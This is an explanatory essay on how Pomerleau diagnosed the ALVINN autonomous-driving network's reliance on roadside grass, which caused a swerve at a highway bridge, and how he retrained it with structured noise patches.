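Sensitivity analysis grew out of a standard procedure in neuroscience. To study a cell in an animal's visual system, researchers such as David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed the animal many stimuli and recorded which ones made the cell respond. Pomerleau did the same with roads and hidden units, but he also knew every outgoing weight, so he could calculate how each response affected the steering. That calculation was needed to understand unit 2, because its responses alone didn't show that it suppressed wrong answers.

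Lehky and Sejnowski (1988) had already argued in *Network model of shape-from-shading* that a unit's function arises from both its receptive and its projective field. Pomerleau agreed but objected to judging that function by looking at the two fields, and his product measures it instead. Gorman and Sejnowski had used a similar product in 1988 to measure the influence of inputs on hidden units. Pomerleau applied the idea to the next layer, to measure the effect of hidden units on the correct output.

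Cluster analysis instead groups input patterns that produce similar activations across the hidden units, and the researcher then looks for what the patterns in each group have in common. The researcher doesn't have to decide beforehand which property of the input to vary. Pomerleau thought cluster analysis was probably more informative than his own method for classification tasks such as recognising speech or letters, which lack an obvious equivalent of road position.

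He proposed using cluster analysis to suggest what property a network uses and sensitivity analysis to test it, and gave a made-up example. Suppose cluster analysis of a letter-recognition network puts b, d and h in one group and f, g, p, q, t and y in another. The network may be using the height of each letter's centre of mass. To test this, a researcher could distort real letters, or invent meaningless ones, so that the centre of mass moves gradually up or down, and record the hidden units' activations. If one unit's activation changes steadily with the height, that supports the hypothesis.

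The example also shows the main limitation of Pomerleau's method, which is that the researcher must choose in advance which continuous properties of the input to vary. Varying the road's position and orientation gives no information about what happens when the road gets wider, the light changes or a car appears.

### Separating the road from the roadside

Road position has a further problem because the parts of a road scene move together. When the van shifts half a metre to the right, the pavement, the painted lines and the grass all move left in the image. If the test images reproduce this movement, a unit that responds to the road and one that responds to the grass can give identical surfaces.

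A simplified unit makes this clear. Let R be the displacement of the road and G that of the roadside, and let the unit's activation be

h = tanh(aR + bG)

If the road and roadside always move together, then R = G and the activation is tanh((a + b)R). The sweep can measure a + b, but not a or b separately. A road detector with a = 1 and b = 0 gives the same activations as a roadside detector with a = 0 and b = 1.

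To separate them, the researcher has to move one while the other stays where it is. The table gives the activations for three such units when a displacement has the value 1:

| Image | Road detector (a = 1, b = 0) | Roadside detector (a = 0, b = 1) | Mixed unit (a = 0.5, b = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both move | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Only the road moves | 0.76 | 0 | 0.46 |
| Only the roadside moves | 0 | 0.76 | 0.46 |

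For ALVINN, a researcher could build these images by taking the pavement and lane lines from one shifted image and the surroundings from another. The correct steering direction depends on the road, so it should stay the same when only the roadside moves. The researcher can then measure how much each hidden unit's contribution and the network's steering change. A simpler version of the test would replace the roadside with a uniform brightness while the road moves.

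The test works best on a highway, where lane lines lie some distance from the grass. On a single-lane road, the edge of the pavement is also the edge of the grass, so moving one without the other leaves a gap that the researcher has to fill. The filling may affect the network, much as the smears did in the first shifted training images. The researcher could measure this effect with a control image that has the same filling but keeps the road and roadside in matching positions.

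Because of the brightness rescaling, a new roadside can also change the values on the road. Swapping the roadside after the rescaling isolates the effect of the roadside pixels, while swapping it before gives a better prediction of how the van would behave when the real roadside changes.

A later paper, *Feature Analysis and Selection for Training an End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Controller* (2017), also separates parts of the scene. It divides the features in images from The Open Racing Car Simulator into three categories, including one for the sky and one for the roadside, and analyses how each affects the performance of trained controllers.

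## Tracing a steering failure to the grass beside the road

On a highway bridge, the lane lines continue but concrete barriers replace the grass. This makes it possible to separate the effect of the road from that of the roadside without editing any images. One of Pomerleau's highway networks reached such a bridge after about four miles and swerved so sharply that the safety driver had to take over.

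### Four miles of highway

Pomerleau trained this network on two miles of a four-lane divided highway, using the shifted images and the pattern buffer that had worked on the bicycle path. For highway driving, he lengthened the lookahead to 45 metres, about two seconds of travel at 50 miles per hour, and limited the sharpest turn to a radius of 100 metres instead of 20. The limit gave finer steps between the 30 steering directions and made a sudden swerve into the next lane less likely. His highway networks drove in the left lane, away from the exit ramps, with the grass median on their left.

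Conditions on the four-mile run were favourable, with no guardrails before the bridge and very little traffic. When other vehicles appeared, the network often swerved towards or away from them, depending on how bright they were compared with the background. The swerves were small, so the safety driver let the run continue. Pomerleau (1992), in *Progress in Neural Network-based Vision for Autonomous Robot Driving*, notes that a typical four-minute training run contains few if any passing cars, and that driving can become erratic when one appears later.

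These swerves came from the same fault. A driver avoiding a passing car would steer away from it whether it was black or white. The network's swerves changed direction with the car's brightness, which suggests that the car's pixels were feeding into a calculation meant for something else in that part of the image.

The vehicle swerved sharply at the bridge. Even with the turning limit, a vehicle at 50 miles per hour on a 100-metre arc moves about 2.5 metres sideways in the first second, roughly two-thirds of the width of an American highway lane.

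### An ordinary image and a guardrail image

To show the cause, Pomerleau compared the network's outputs on two low-resolution highway images. In the ordinary one, the grass is a dark triangle in the upper left corner. The yellow line at the edge of the road is a thin dark stripe parallel to the triangle's edge, and the dashed white lane markings are faint light marks towards the upper right. On this image, the network's hill of activation was almost exactly where it should have been.

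The second image is similar, but a guardrail runs along the left side of the road, and the triangle in the corner is bright. For this image, the hill was far from the correct direction. Pomerleau considered the change to the scene minor because, at least in theory, enough of the usual features remained for the same network to drive accurately.

Replacing grass with a barrier changes the image on ALVINN's input retina more than it would change a passenger's view. Grass appears dark on the retina, while grey steel and concrete appear about as bright as pavement in daylight, so the pixels where a barrier covers the grass can go from one end of the brightness scale to the other.

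Two images could be a fluke, so Pomerleau also measured the steering error on a sequence of 180 test images, 32 of which had a guardrail on the left. He again measured error as the difference in curvature from the driver's arc. The average error on the guardrail images was more than twice the average for the whole set. Pomerleau plotted the averages as bars and gave no exact values in the text.

The comparison understates the effect, because the average for the whole set includes the guardrail images. If the average over all 180 images is E and the average over the 32 is 2E, then the other 148 images must average

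(180E − 32 · 2E) / 148 = 0.78E

The guardrail images would then have about 2.6 times the error of the rest, and the true ratio was higher because the real figure was more than 2E. But the 32 images came from the same sequence, and successive views of one guardrail are much alike, so they provide less evidence than images of 32 guardrails on different roads would.

Pomerleau concluded that the network would have driven off the road and crashed if it had been steering along the stretch with the guardrail. He predicted this from recorded images, in which the human driver kept the vehicle in its lane whatever the network's output. The same kind of failure had already happened at the bridge.

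### Large weights in the upper corners

Pomerleau then looked at the network's weight diagrams. All four hidden units had relatively large weights from the pixels in the upper corners of the retina and much smaller ones from the centre and bottom. The lane lines that a human driver would follow had little influence.

He attributed the network's use of the left corner to its training. Throughout the training stretch, the left edge of the scene contained only grass, and the size of the dark triangle indicated well how sharply to turn. The further left the vehicle was in its lane, the larger the triangle and the further right the vehicle had to steer. He attributed the use of the right corner to its consistent appearance during training as well.

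The link between the triangle and the steering comes from perspective. Suppose that the ground is flat, the road is straight, and the top of the image lies at the horizon. The edge of the grass then runs from the middle of the top row, where parallel lines on the ground meet, down to the left border. If the camera moves closer to the grass, this line becomes steeper and reaches the border further down. The area A of the triangle is inversely proportional to the sideways distance y between the camera and the edge of the grass:

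A ∝ 1/y

If the grass starts 3 metres to the left and the vehicle drifts half a metre towards it, the triangle grows by 20%. If the vehicle drifts half a metre the other way, the triangle shrinks by about 14%. Turning the vehicle to the left also enlarges the triangle, because the scene shifts to the right in the image. Drifting left and turning left both require steering to the right, so the triangle's size alone indicates the correct direction to steer for either error.

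The network had to learn very gentle corrections from this cue. With a lookahead of 45 metres, the steering formula for the shifted training images corrects a half-metre drift with an arc about two kilometres in radius. Small changes in the triangle were therefore supposed to cause small changes in the steering, but a barrier changes the brightness of the entire triangle at once.

### A worked example for one hidden unit

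An invented hidden unit shows how much difference this can make. Suppose that 30 pixels in the upper left corner each have a weight of -0.05, grass has a brightness of -1, and pavement and barriers have a brightness of +1. The rest of the image and the bias together add -0.5 to the unit's sum.

| Upper left corner | Contribution of the corner | Total sum | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grass on all 30 pixels | +1.5 | 1.0 | 0.76 |
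| Grass on 25, pavement on 5 | +1.0 | 0.5 | 0.46 |
| Grass on 20, pavement on 10 | +0.5 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| Barrier on all 30 | -1.5 | -2.0 | -0.96 |

If the vehicle is centred in its lane when the grass covers 25 pixels, the first three rows represent ordinary driving. The activation rises as the vehicle drifts left and falls as it drifts right, so positive outgoing weights to the right-turn outputs would produce sensible steering. No individual weight is large, but their effects add up because the pixels all change together.

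The barrier takes the activation from somewhere between 0 and 0.76 to -0.96, far outside the range in the first three rows. The unit responds to a bright barrier as it would to pavement covering the whole corner, which would normally mean the vehicle was much too far to the right. It would therefore push the steering hard to the left, towards the barrier. Pomerleau's description of the bridge doesn't mention the direction of the swerve, so this prediction can't be checked against it.

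The same arithmetic can explain why the swerves at passing cars depended on the cars' brightness. A car covers a patch of pixels with large weights. A dark car and a bright car change the hidden unit's sum in opposite directions, and a car that matches the background leaves it nearly unchanged.

The corner in this example can also cause trouble in a second way. In the first three rows, 20 of the 30 pixels are always grass. They contribute a constant +1.0, so they provide no information about the vehicle's position and act as an extra bias. At the barrier, their contribution changes to -1.0, which accounts for 2.0 of the total drop of 3.0 from a fully grassy corner. A hidden unit could therefore react strongly to a barrier even if it made little use of the size of the grass patch. Large corner weights fit either explanation, and a real network could combine the two.

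### Grass, guardrails and the brightness scale

The weight diagrams and the image tests support different parts of Pomerleau's diagnosis. The large weights show that a change in the upper corners could strongly affect the hidden units, but not how much the steering would change, since some contributions may cancel. In the image tests, the network did steer wrongly where there was a guardrail. However, photographs with and without a guardrail differ in more than the corner pixels, so these tests alone don't show that the corners caused the error.

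Another difference comes from the brightness rescaling, which can change the road's values when the grass disappears. Suppose that grass with an original brightness of 0.36 sets the dark end of the scale (-1) and the bright end (+1) is at 0.85. Sunlit pavement at 0.80 is then rescaled to about +0.80. If a barrier at 0.95 replaces the grass and becomes the new bright end, and shaded pavement at 0.65 becomes the new dark end, the sunlit pavement's value drops to 0 even though its original brightness hasn't changed. The drop would be smaller if enough grass remained elsewhere in the image. Pomerleau's comparison doesn't separate this effect from that of the corner itself.

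The guardrail images also don't show whether the corner pixels served as a measure of the vehicle's position or as an accidental bias. Shifting the grass while keeping the lane lines in place would test the first possibility, and changing the brightness of only the pixels that were grass throughout training would test the second.

Pomerleau made an image that would suit a simpler test. It is identical to his ordinary highway image, except that the grass patch is very light instead of very dark. He made it to illustrate the altered training images he later used to fix the problem, and he reports no steering output for it from the network that failed. Running it through that network after the rescaling step would have changed only the corner of the input.

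Retraining provides some indirect evidence that the corners caused the failure. A network trained with such alterations had much smaller weights in the upper corners, and it steered correctly on the same guardrail image and across the same bridge. However, retraining also changed the rest of the network, including how strongly it responded to the left lane line, so the smaller corner weights may not be the only reason it steered correctly.

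Pomerleau measured the error on images with a guardrail, but the drive ended at the concrete barriers of a bridge, which can also differ from the approaching road in its surface or the width of its shoulders. He treated both the guardrail and the barriers as objects replacing the grass. That is the simplest explanation, since the corner weights were large and both objects changed the same region. The least certain part is how much of the swerve came from the size of the patch and how much from its brightness.

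### A ditch on the other side

Pomerleau describes a second failure of this kind, on a poorly defined dirt road with a distinct ditch along its right side. A network learned to drive the road in one direction without difficulty. When he tested the network in the opposite direction, it stayed on the road but swerved from side to side.

The hidden units again suggested why. The road differed so little from the surrounding ground that the network had formed only weak road detectors and depended heavily on the ditch. On the way back, the ditch was on the left, and the weak road detectors could keep the vehicle on the road but not hold it steady.

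On the dirt road, the cue was still present and looked much the same, but it was in the wrong place. The network failed only partially, so it had clearly learned something about the road itself. Otherwise it would have left the road once the ditch had changed sides. The failure at the highway bridge had left this in doubt.

Driving a road in the opposite direction is an easy way to check whether a network relies on a cue found on only one side. Networks trained on the paved bicycle path passed this test at up to 10 miles per hour, and Pomerleau took it as evidence that they had learned general features of such roads rather than peculiarities of that stretch. But if grass grows on both sides, a network that steers by the grass could still pass, because dark grass borders the bright pavement on the left and right in either direction. A change in the roadside is a better test of that dependence.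 The bicycle path included such a change, from a grassy field to a wood with bare dirt beside the pavement.

### Snow

Snow caused a more general failure. On the bicycle path, a network trained in any one of sunny, cloudy or rainy weather could also drive in the other two. But a network trained without snow couldn't drive when snow covered the ground beside the road. A network trained with snow on the ground had no trouble in those conditions, but it couldn't drive once the snow was gone.

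Snow makes the path darker on the retina than its surroundings, when it is usually brighter. The earlier eight-pixel filter for a whole road, with weights (-1, 1, 1, 1, -1, 0, 0, 0), gives a sum of 5 for a bright road on pixels 2 to 4. For a dark road on the same pixels with bright snow around it, the sum is -5, the filter's lowest possible response, even though the road is in the position the filter is meant to detect.

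If every retina value changes sign and the hidden units have no bias, every hidden unit's activation changes sign too, because tanh(−a) = −tanh(a). Each hidden unit's contribution to each output then reverses, so the units that normally raise the correct output and lower the others do the opposite. Real snow scenes aren't exact negatives of summer scenes, and real hidden units have biases, but the calculation shows why the failure was so complete.

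The network could fail in snow even if it didn't depend on the roadside alone. A filter that responds only to the boundary between road and roadside still works only when the expected side is brighter. For the same reason, a network that passed the guardrail test by following a dark yellow line could still fail if the line were brighter than the pavement around it.

The network was large enough to learn to drive both with and without snow. Pomerleau trained a single network to do so by collecting images in both conditions beforehand and training on them as one batch, whereas a normal session of on-the-fly training included only that day's weather. His early artificial images had included roads lighter and darker than their surroundings, and networks trained on them could drive on either. Learning both took considerably longer, and he stopped training for it because real roads so rarely changed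 from one to the other.

### Later versions of the story

The failure at the bridge became one of the better-known stories about neural networks. Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?*, a reprint of Davide Castelvecchi's 2016 feature in *Nature*, opens with it. Castelvecchi quotes Pomerleau and evidently spoke to him. His account matches the thesis on the central point, that the network had been using the grass and failed at a bridge, but differs in several details.

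| | Pomerleau's thesis | Castelvecchi's article |
|---|---|---|
| Road | Four-lane divided highway | City streets |
| Who intervened | The safety driver | Pomerleau himself |
| Diagnosis | Weight diagrams and steering on guardrail images | Extensive tests of the network's responses to visual stimuli |
| Role of the grass | Size of the patch indicated how sharply to turn | Roadsides indicated the direction of the road |

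Some of these conflicting details can be reconciled. Pomerleau doesn't name the safety driver in his account of the run, so he may have grabbed the wheel himself. The thesis is the better source on the type of road, because Pomerleau wrote it within about a year of the 1991 events that Castelvecchi describes, and the highway is central to its explanation. The left lane of a divided highway has grass beside it for miles, unlike most city streets.

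The two accounts of the diagnosis teach readers different lessons. Castelvecchi presents the network as opaque, with its knowledge spread out and extremely hard to decipher, and writes that Pomerleau found the problem only after extensive testing. In the thesis, the problem is visible in drawings of four hidden units. Pomerleau also tested the network extensively with varied images for his sensitivity analysis, and a summary of the whole thesis could easily merge that testing with the diagnosis. But his published explanation of this failure begins with a pair of images and a weight diagram.

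Robohub's *DART noise injection for robust imitation learning*, an article on a method for training robots from demonstrations, uses ALVINN to illustrate a different fault. The fault is covariate shift, a mismatch between the inputs a system receives in training and those it receives in use. In the article's example, the car drifts to the side.

Pomerleau had already trained the network that failed at the bridge on shifted and rotated images, his remedy for such drifting. Images of the bridge would have been unfamiliar even if the steering up to that point had been perfect, so more practice recovering on grassy stretches could not have prepared the network for them.

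People often tell a story about tanks to make a similar point. In the usual version, researchers train a neural network to find tanks in photographs, and it seems to work until somebody notices that the photographs with tanks were taken in different weather from those without, and that the network has learned to recognise the weather. People who tell the story usually don't name the researchers or cite a published experiment. Loehr (2018), in *AI RFI Response*, a comment submitted to a US government programme on computing research, cites Neil Fraser's "Neural Network Follies" and, directly after it, Gwern Branwen's essay "The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend".

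The grass case is a better example to cite because it has a named network and author, a count of the test images, and a weight diagram that readers can compare with the explanation. Pomerleau also described what he did, so readers can find the weak points in the diagnosis, such as the effect of the brightness rescaling, and design a test for them.

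## Why training favoured the grass

The highway network could have steered by the left lane line, which ran parallel to the edge of the grass. As the vehicle drifted or turned, the line and the grass moved across the retina together. The two miles of training road had no bridge or guardrail, so either cue would have indicated the right direction. Pomerleau had already written in 1990, after the failure beside the ditch, that individual ALVINN networks tend to rely on any image feature that consistently goes with the correct steering. The grass was such a feature, and its size and the way Pomerleau made his training images help explain why it became the main cue.

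### A large patch and a thin line

A hidden unit can measure the size of a patch more easily than the position of a line. For example, in a row of eight pixels where pavement has a brightness of +1, dark grass (-1) might cover the left end up to a certain pixel, or a single dark pixel might represent a yellow line. The table shows the unit's sum as the grass edge or the line moves right.

| Position of edge or line | Grass, all weights -0.1 | Line, all weights -0.1 | Line, weights falling from 0.35 to -0.35 |
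|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel 2 | -0.4 | -0.6 | -0.5 |
| Pixel 3 | -0.2 | -0.6 | -0.3 |
| Pixel 4 | 0.0 | -0.6 | -0.1 |

With equal weights, the sum rises by 0.2 for each extra pixel of grass. The same weights can't locate the line, because one dark pixel has the same effect wherever it lies. For the sum to change by 0.2 for each pixel the line moves, the unit needs weights that fall steadily across the row. The squares of those weights add up to 0.42, compared with 0.08 for the equal weights. Weight decay shrinks large weights more, so it favours the grass over the line as a cue.

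The network also learns the grass faster. Back-propagation changes each weight in proportion to its pixel's value. If 30 grass pixels and three line pixels carry the same information, the first update changes the unit's response to the grass ten times as much as its response to the line. As the grass reduces the error, the error signal shrinks for every weight, and the line's weights stop growing. In the simplest case, where all the weights start at zero and both cues are perfect, the grass ends up supplying 30/33, or 91%, of the response.

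This can't be the whole explanation, because it gives every pixel the same weight, whereas Pomerleau's diagrams show larger weights in the corners than in the centre. The line probably also showed up less reliably on the retina than the grass did, because each retina unit averages about eight randomly chosen pixels from its block of the camera image. A block full of grass always comes out dark, but if a line covers an eighth of a block, the chance that all eight pixels miss it is (7/8)⁸, or about 34%.

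Size had a similar effect in a method that Pomerleau tried without a network. A program compared each new image with stored ones, pixel by pixel, and copied the steering from the closest match. In his example, a car beside the lane covers far more pixels than the lane lines, so the closest match is an image with a similar car but the wrong steering direction. A network can learn to give the lane lines more weight than the car, but only if its training images show that the car doesn't predict the correct steering.

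### How the shifted images strengthened the cue

When a driver stays in the middle of the lane on a straight road, the patch of grass hardly changes size, so the network gets little evidence about it. Most of the variation came from the 14 shifted and rotated copies of each camera image. To make a copy, the program moved every point on the ground, including the grass, and calculated the new steering target from the same movement. This method implies that the patch grew and shrank in step with the target, though Pomerleau doesn't discuss the effect on the grass cue. The copies taught the network to recover from the edge of the lane, and it could learn to do so from the grass as well as from the line.

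The network had learned to use the smears in the first shifted images as a cue in much the same way. Pomerleau could remove the smears, but the grass was a real part of the scene.

Rotations probably mattered more than sideways shifts on the highway. Pomerleau notes that a shift of 0.6 metres moves the road about a third of the way across the bottom of the Navlab's image. Distant ground, near the top of the image, moves much less. A rotation moves near and distant ground by about the same amount. With the camera's 42-degree field of view, a 6-degree rotation moves the image by four or five of the retina's 32 columns.

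With a lookahead of 45 metres, a rotation of one degree puts the vehicle 45 · sin 1°, or 0.79 metres, wide of its target point, which is more than the largest sideways shift. If Pomerleau kept his usual ranges for the highway, most of the variation in the steering targets came from rotation, which the network could detect in the upper corners of the image as well as at the bottom.

An earlier network did learn the lane lines. Pomerleau trained it on a lined two-lane highway and drew the weights of its five hidden units at four points during training. Diagonal bands gradually appeared in the weights, and he identified them as detectors for the yellow centre line and the white line at the road's right edge. The retina therefore had enough resolution to detect painted lines.

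Two differences might explain the result. The yellow line on this road ran down the middle of the pavement, away from the grass. The training images were also shifted only sideways, by up to 1.75 metres. These shifts are largest at the bottom of the image, where the lines are widest. Pomerleau didn't test the two differences separately.

### Why more driving might not have helped

Pomerleau had warned in the first ALVINN paper that a network would perform poorly if its live training images lacked enough variety for the conditions ahead. He doubted that a longer training drive, with some bridges in it, was the right remedy. One reason was that his long-term goal was a cruise control that could steer, and a long training period would make such a product impractical.

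The second reason applies even with unlimited training time. Bridges are rare, and the grass is a good guide almost everywhere else. A network that uses the grass can therefore have a lower total error than one that ignores it, even if it steers badly on every bridge.

Suppose that using the grass lowers the squared error by 0.10 on an ordinary image and raises it by 4.0 on a bridge image. If p is the share of bridge images, using the grass pays as long as

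0.10 · (1 − p) > 4.0 · p

This holds until p reaches 0.10/4.10, or about 2.4%. On two miles of road, that corresponds to a bridge nearly 80 metres long.

The hill of activation gives these invented numbers a meaning. If the outputs form a clean hill that is D units out of place, the squared error, added up over all the outputs, is about

7.9 · (1 − exp(−D²/20))

An error of 0.10 then corresponds to a hill half a unit out of place, and 4.0 to one just under four units out. The error levels off at larger distances. A hill 10 units out of place gives an error of about 7.9, and one 15 units out gives hardly any more, although the vehicle would turn much more sharply. Even if the network chose a wildly wrong direction on every bridge, using the grass would still lower its average error as long as bridges made up less than about 1.2% of the images.

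A network can also rely on the grass to some degree. Let a be the degree of reliance, from 0 to 1, and suppose that the avoidable error is 0.10 · (1 − a)² on ordinary images and 4.0 · a² on bridges. The average error is lowest when

a = 0.10(1 − p) / (0.10(1 − p) + 4.0p)

| Share of bridge images | Change in average error from full reliance | Best degree of reliance | Error left on bridges |
|---|---|---|---|
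| 0% | -0.10 | 1.00 | 4.0 |
| 1% | -0.06 | 0.71 | 2.0 |
| 2.4% | 0.00 | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| 5% | +0.11 | 0.32 | 0.4 |
| 10% | +0.31 | 0.18 | 0.1 |

More bridges would thus weaken the dependence gradually. At 1%, the network would still make half the original squared error on bridges.

Training on the fly complicates the calculation, because the network learns from a buffer of only 200 patterns at a time. At 50 miles per hour, the vehicle covers about 56 metres in each 2.5-second cycle, so an 80-metre bridge would appear in one or two camera images. With their shifted copies, they would take up 15 to 30 places in the buffer, or 7.5% to 15% of it, well above the threshold. But the program replaces 15 patterns each cycle, so a pattern lasts about half a minute on average. The next stretch of grass could then undo what the network had learned on the bridge. This fits Pomerleau's remark that a network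 doesn't learn enough from a brief exposure to a rare scene.

The argument assumes that the network can do better on one kind of image only by doing worse on the other. A network could do well on both by recognising barriers and switching to the lane line, but bridges are rare, so it would have few examples to learn this from. Pomerleau reports no long training run that would show whether the network learns to switch.

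### Ruts, rails and driveways

The freedom to use any feature that worked was also ALVINN's main strength. According to Pomerleau, once the road generator was ready, half an hour of back-propagation produced a fairly successful road follower. Carnegie Mellon's vision and navigation groups had needed many months of programming and tuning to reach a similar level.

Some of the later test roads did not fit a programmer's usual description of a road. One was a pair of parallel wheel ruts with grass between them and on both sides. A program that sorts pixels into road and non-road, then fits a trapezoid to the road, can make mistakes there because grass appears in both regions. ALVINN learned to steer by the position and direction of the ruts.

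Another route ran beside a railway and had no consistent road features. Pomerleau turned the camera slightly to bring the rails into view and drove parallel to them. After about four minutes, the network could steer by keeping the rails in the right place in the image.

A network also learned to drive backwards using a camera on the rear of the vehicle. In that camera's picture, a road on the right requires a left turn. The human trainer couldn't get used to this, so he used the mirrors instead. With them, he could reliably keep to the narrow bicycle path only up to 7 miles per hour. The network, which started with no driving habits, reached 10 miles per hour.

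On suburban streets, a network had to learn to ignore driveways, which joined the road at right angles. The streets had two lanes but no painted lines, and often only one edge of the road was in view. After about four minutes of training, the network kept to the right and drove half a mile at up to 13 miles per hour.

A few minutes of driving on a street with driveways produces many images with a driveway and many without, and the driver steers the same way in both cases. The training images from the highway had no comparable stretch without grass.

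The bicycle path networks that also drove in the opposite direction can't have memorised the sequence of turns, because the path has five sharp curves and every left turn becomes a right turn on the way back. They may still have steered by the grass on both sides. The test also required accurate steering, since the path was 2.9 metres wide on average and the vehicles were 2.55 metres wide, which left less than 20 centimetres on each side.

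### Whether the grass was a mistake

Pomerleau called the grass an irrelevant feature, but in the same argument he described the size of the patch as a good indicator of the correct steering over many miles of highway. Back-propagation adjusted the weights to match the steering targets, and the grass helped to match them. Using the grass was not a mistake on the training images, because it gave accurate information on a highway with an unbroken grass median. After training, the network drove for about four miles.

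The argument against steering by the grass is that the vehicle was meant to stay in its lane. If a road crew widened the paved shoulder by half a metre, the edge of the grass would move but the correct steering would stay the same. If the crew instead repainted the lanes half a metre to the right, the vehicle should follow the paint, even though the grass hadn't moved.

The training images can't show which of these views is right, because the road and roadside move together in them, as in a sweep that moves both. A network that steered by the grass, one that steered by the lane markings and one that averaged the two would all produce the same outputs and errors on any number of such images.

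Telling them apart requires knowing the task, which determines what the vehicle should do when the cues disagree. It also requires knowing where the network will drive, because a cue that fails only in places the vehicle never visits does no harm. The next table applies both tests to the cues that ALVINN networks used.

| Cue | Should the steering change if only the cue moves? | Does the cue last where the network is meant to drive? |
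|---|---|---|
| Grass on the highway median | No | No, bridges and guardrails interrupt it |
| Left lane line | Yes | Nearly always |
| Wheel ruts | Yes | Yes, on that track |
| Railway rails | Yes | Yes, beside that railway |
| Ditch on the right | No | Only in one direction |
| Smear in a shifted image | No | No, live images have none |

Like the median grass, the rails lay beside the vehicle's path, but Pomerleau counted steering by them as a success because the task was to drive parallel to them. If the highway task had been to stay a fixed distance from the median, the edge of the grass would have been the right cue. Lane lines are not inherently the right cue. On an unlined road, the boundary with the grass may be the best guide available, and after roadworks, old paint can mark a lane that no longer exists.

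The network relied on the grass far too heavily for the highway driving Pomerleau wanted, which included bridges. It could still have used the grass as a minor aid, as long as it could steer by the lane line alone when the grass disappeared. The training data lacked examples showing that the correct direction stays the same without the grass. A single bridge image, paired with the driver's steering, would have shown this, but among thousands of ordinary images it would have had almost no effect on the total error.

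## Training the network to ignore the roadside

Pomerleau made the missing examples by altering part of the scene in existing images with software and keeping the driver's steering as the target. He first tried a standard kind of random noise, which made the network steer worse. Artificial patches that resembled guardrails and cars worked much better.

### Gaussian noise

Gaussian noise changes each pixel by its own random amount, drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. In *Kernel Regression and Backpropagation Training with Noise*, Koistinen and Holmstrom describe noisy training inputs as one proposed way to make a network perform better on new data. They relate the method to kernel regression, which predicts a value by averaging over similar examples. The usual reasoning is that a network can't rely on quirks of individual training images if noise keeps disturbing them.

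Pomerleau had an encouraging precedent for training with noise. In 1991, Sietsma and Dow had trained networks to classify sine waves by frequency, regardless of where in its cycle each wave began. Each wave consisted of 64 input values. A network trained with noise misclassified 0.5% of new, clean waves, compared with 17% for a network trained without it.

He repeated the experiment with the images that had produced the grass-dependent network. The noise had a standard deviation between 0.4 and 1.2, on a retina where brightness runs only from -1 to 1. At every noise level, the new network steered less accurately on the full set of 180 test images than the one trained without noise, and it did particularly badly on the 32 with a guardrail.

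One of the noisy training images showed him why. The noise had hidden the lane markings, but the large patch of grass in the upper left corner was still plainly visible. Averaging over many pixels cancels most of the noise, because the random additions are as often negative as positive. If the noise on each pixel has a standard deviation of σ, the noise on the average of n pixels has a standard deviation of σ/√n:

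| Noise per pixel | Noise on the average of 100 pixels | Noise on the average of 10 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| 1.2 | 0.12 | 0.38 |

Dark grass and bright pavement differ by almost 2 on the retina, so even the strongest noise barely affects a patch of 100 grass pixels. A painted line covers only part of each retina pixel it crosses and might differ from the pavement by 0.5. With noise of 0.8 per pixel, a ten-pixel line would stand out from the noise by a factor of two, and the patch of grass by a factor of 25.

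The noise also changes which weights are best. For a unit that passes on its weighted sum y unchanged, with a target of t, the average squared error under noise is

(t − y)² + σ²(w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²)

The second term penalises large weights, much as weight decay does. In the earlier row of eight pixels, the squared weights added up to 0.08 for the grass detector and 0.42 for the line detector. Both detectors respond equally strongly when their cue moves by one pixel, but noise of 0.8 would add about 0.05 to the grass detector's squared error and 0.27 to the line detector's, a difference that grows with the noise.

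Sietsma and Dow's task didn't involve a large, unreliable feature and a small, reliable one, because a sine wave's frequency shows in the pattern across all 64 inputs. On the highway, the larger feature was unreliable because guardrails and barriers could hide it.

### Patches that resemble objects

The disturbances that matter in driving, such as a guardrail or a passing car, look very different from Gaussian noise because each covers a connected region of the image. Pomerleau judged that one uniform brightness reasonably approximated most such objects. An object can appear and hide what lies behind it, or disappear and reveal it. It can also change brightness, as a centre line does when the paint switches from white to yellow. Pomerleau estimated that these features cover from a few tens of retina pixels, for a lane marking or guardrail, to several hundred, for a passing truck.

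His structured noise adds or changes one such region at a time:

1. Each time a training pattern comes up, the program decides at random whether to alter it. It alters about three presentations out of four. The clean ones preserve the network's ability to handle ordinary images.
2. The program picks a random starting pixel, with a higher probability for pixels near either upper corner.
3. From that pixel, it grows a region of connected pixels whose brightness lies within a fixed threshold of the starting pixel's.
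4. If the region is about as large as a real feature, the program treats it as one and gives the whole region a new random brightness. If the new brightness matches the surroundings, the feature disappears.
5. If the region is too small or too large, the program treats it as background. It draws a new patch there and fills it with a random uniform brightness that contrasts with the area around it.
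6. The network trains on the altered image with the original steering target. The next time the pattern comes up, the program makes a fresh choice.

Pomerleau also says the choice between steps 4 and 5 is random, with a bias towards removing a feature where one seems to exist, but he gives no probabilities. He used at most one patch per image because networks trained that way could also handle several.

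The buffer usually holds 200 patterns. Each pattern stays for about 13 cycles, so the network sees it roughly ten times with a patch and three times without. A session of 100 cycles, which takes about four minutes of driving, has 20,000 presentations, of which about 15,000 contain a patch.

That changes the earlier calculation about rare bridges. If one patch in three alters the grass, the grass is misleading in 25% of the presentations. With the same invented errors as before, the best reliance on the grass falls from 0.71, when bridges make up 1% of the images, to 0.07. The remaining squared error on bridges falls from 2.0 to 0.02.

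The bias towards the corners matters because a lane line also covers a few tens of pixels. Without it, the program would erase lines much more often, and the network would be less likely to learn to rely on them rather than on the grass. Pomerleau based the bias on his own knowledge of driving, in which objects beside the road come and go more often than the markings in front of the vehicle. He acknowledged that the rule fails in traffic, where a car directly ahead can hide the middle of the scene.

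### Drawing a patch from the network's own weights

The program needs a shape for each patch it adds. Features in road images tend to point towards the vanishing point, where parallel lines on the ground meet. The hidden units' receptive fields already contained bands that converged towards the top of the retina, so Pomerleau used those bands as templates. This was simpler and more general than calculating the direction from the camera's position.

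The program picks one hidden unit, h, at random and treats its incoming weights as an image. Starting from pixel s, it includes pixel i in the patch if

α|wᵢₕ − wₛₕ| + (1 − α)‖i − s‖ < T

Here wᵢₕ and wₛₕ are the weights from the two pixels to the hidden unit, ‖i − s‖ is the distance between the pixels on the retina, and T is a threshold that limits the patch's size. The first term keeps the patch on pixels with similar weights, and the second keeps it compact. Pomerleau chose α at random between 0.1 and 0.3 for each image.

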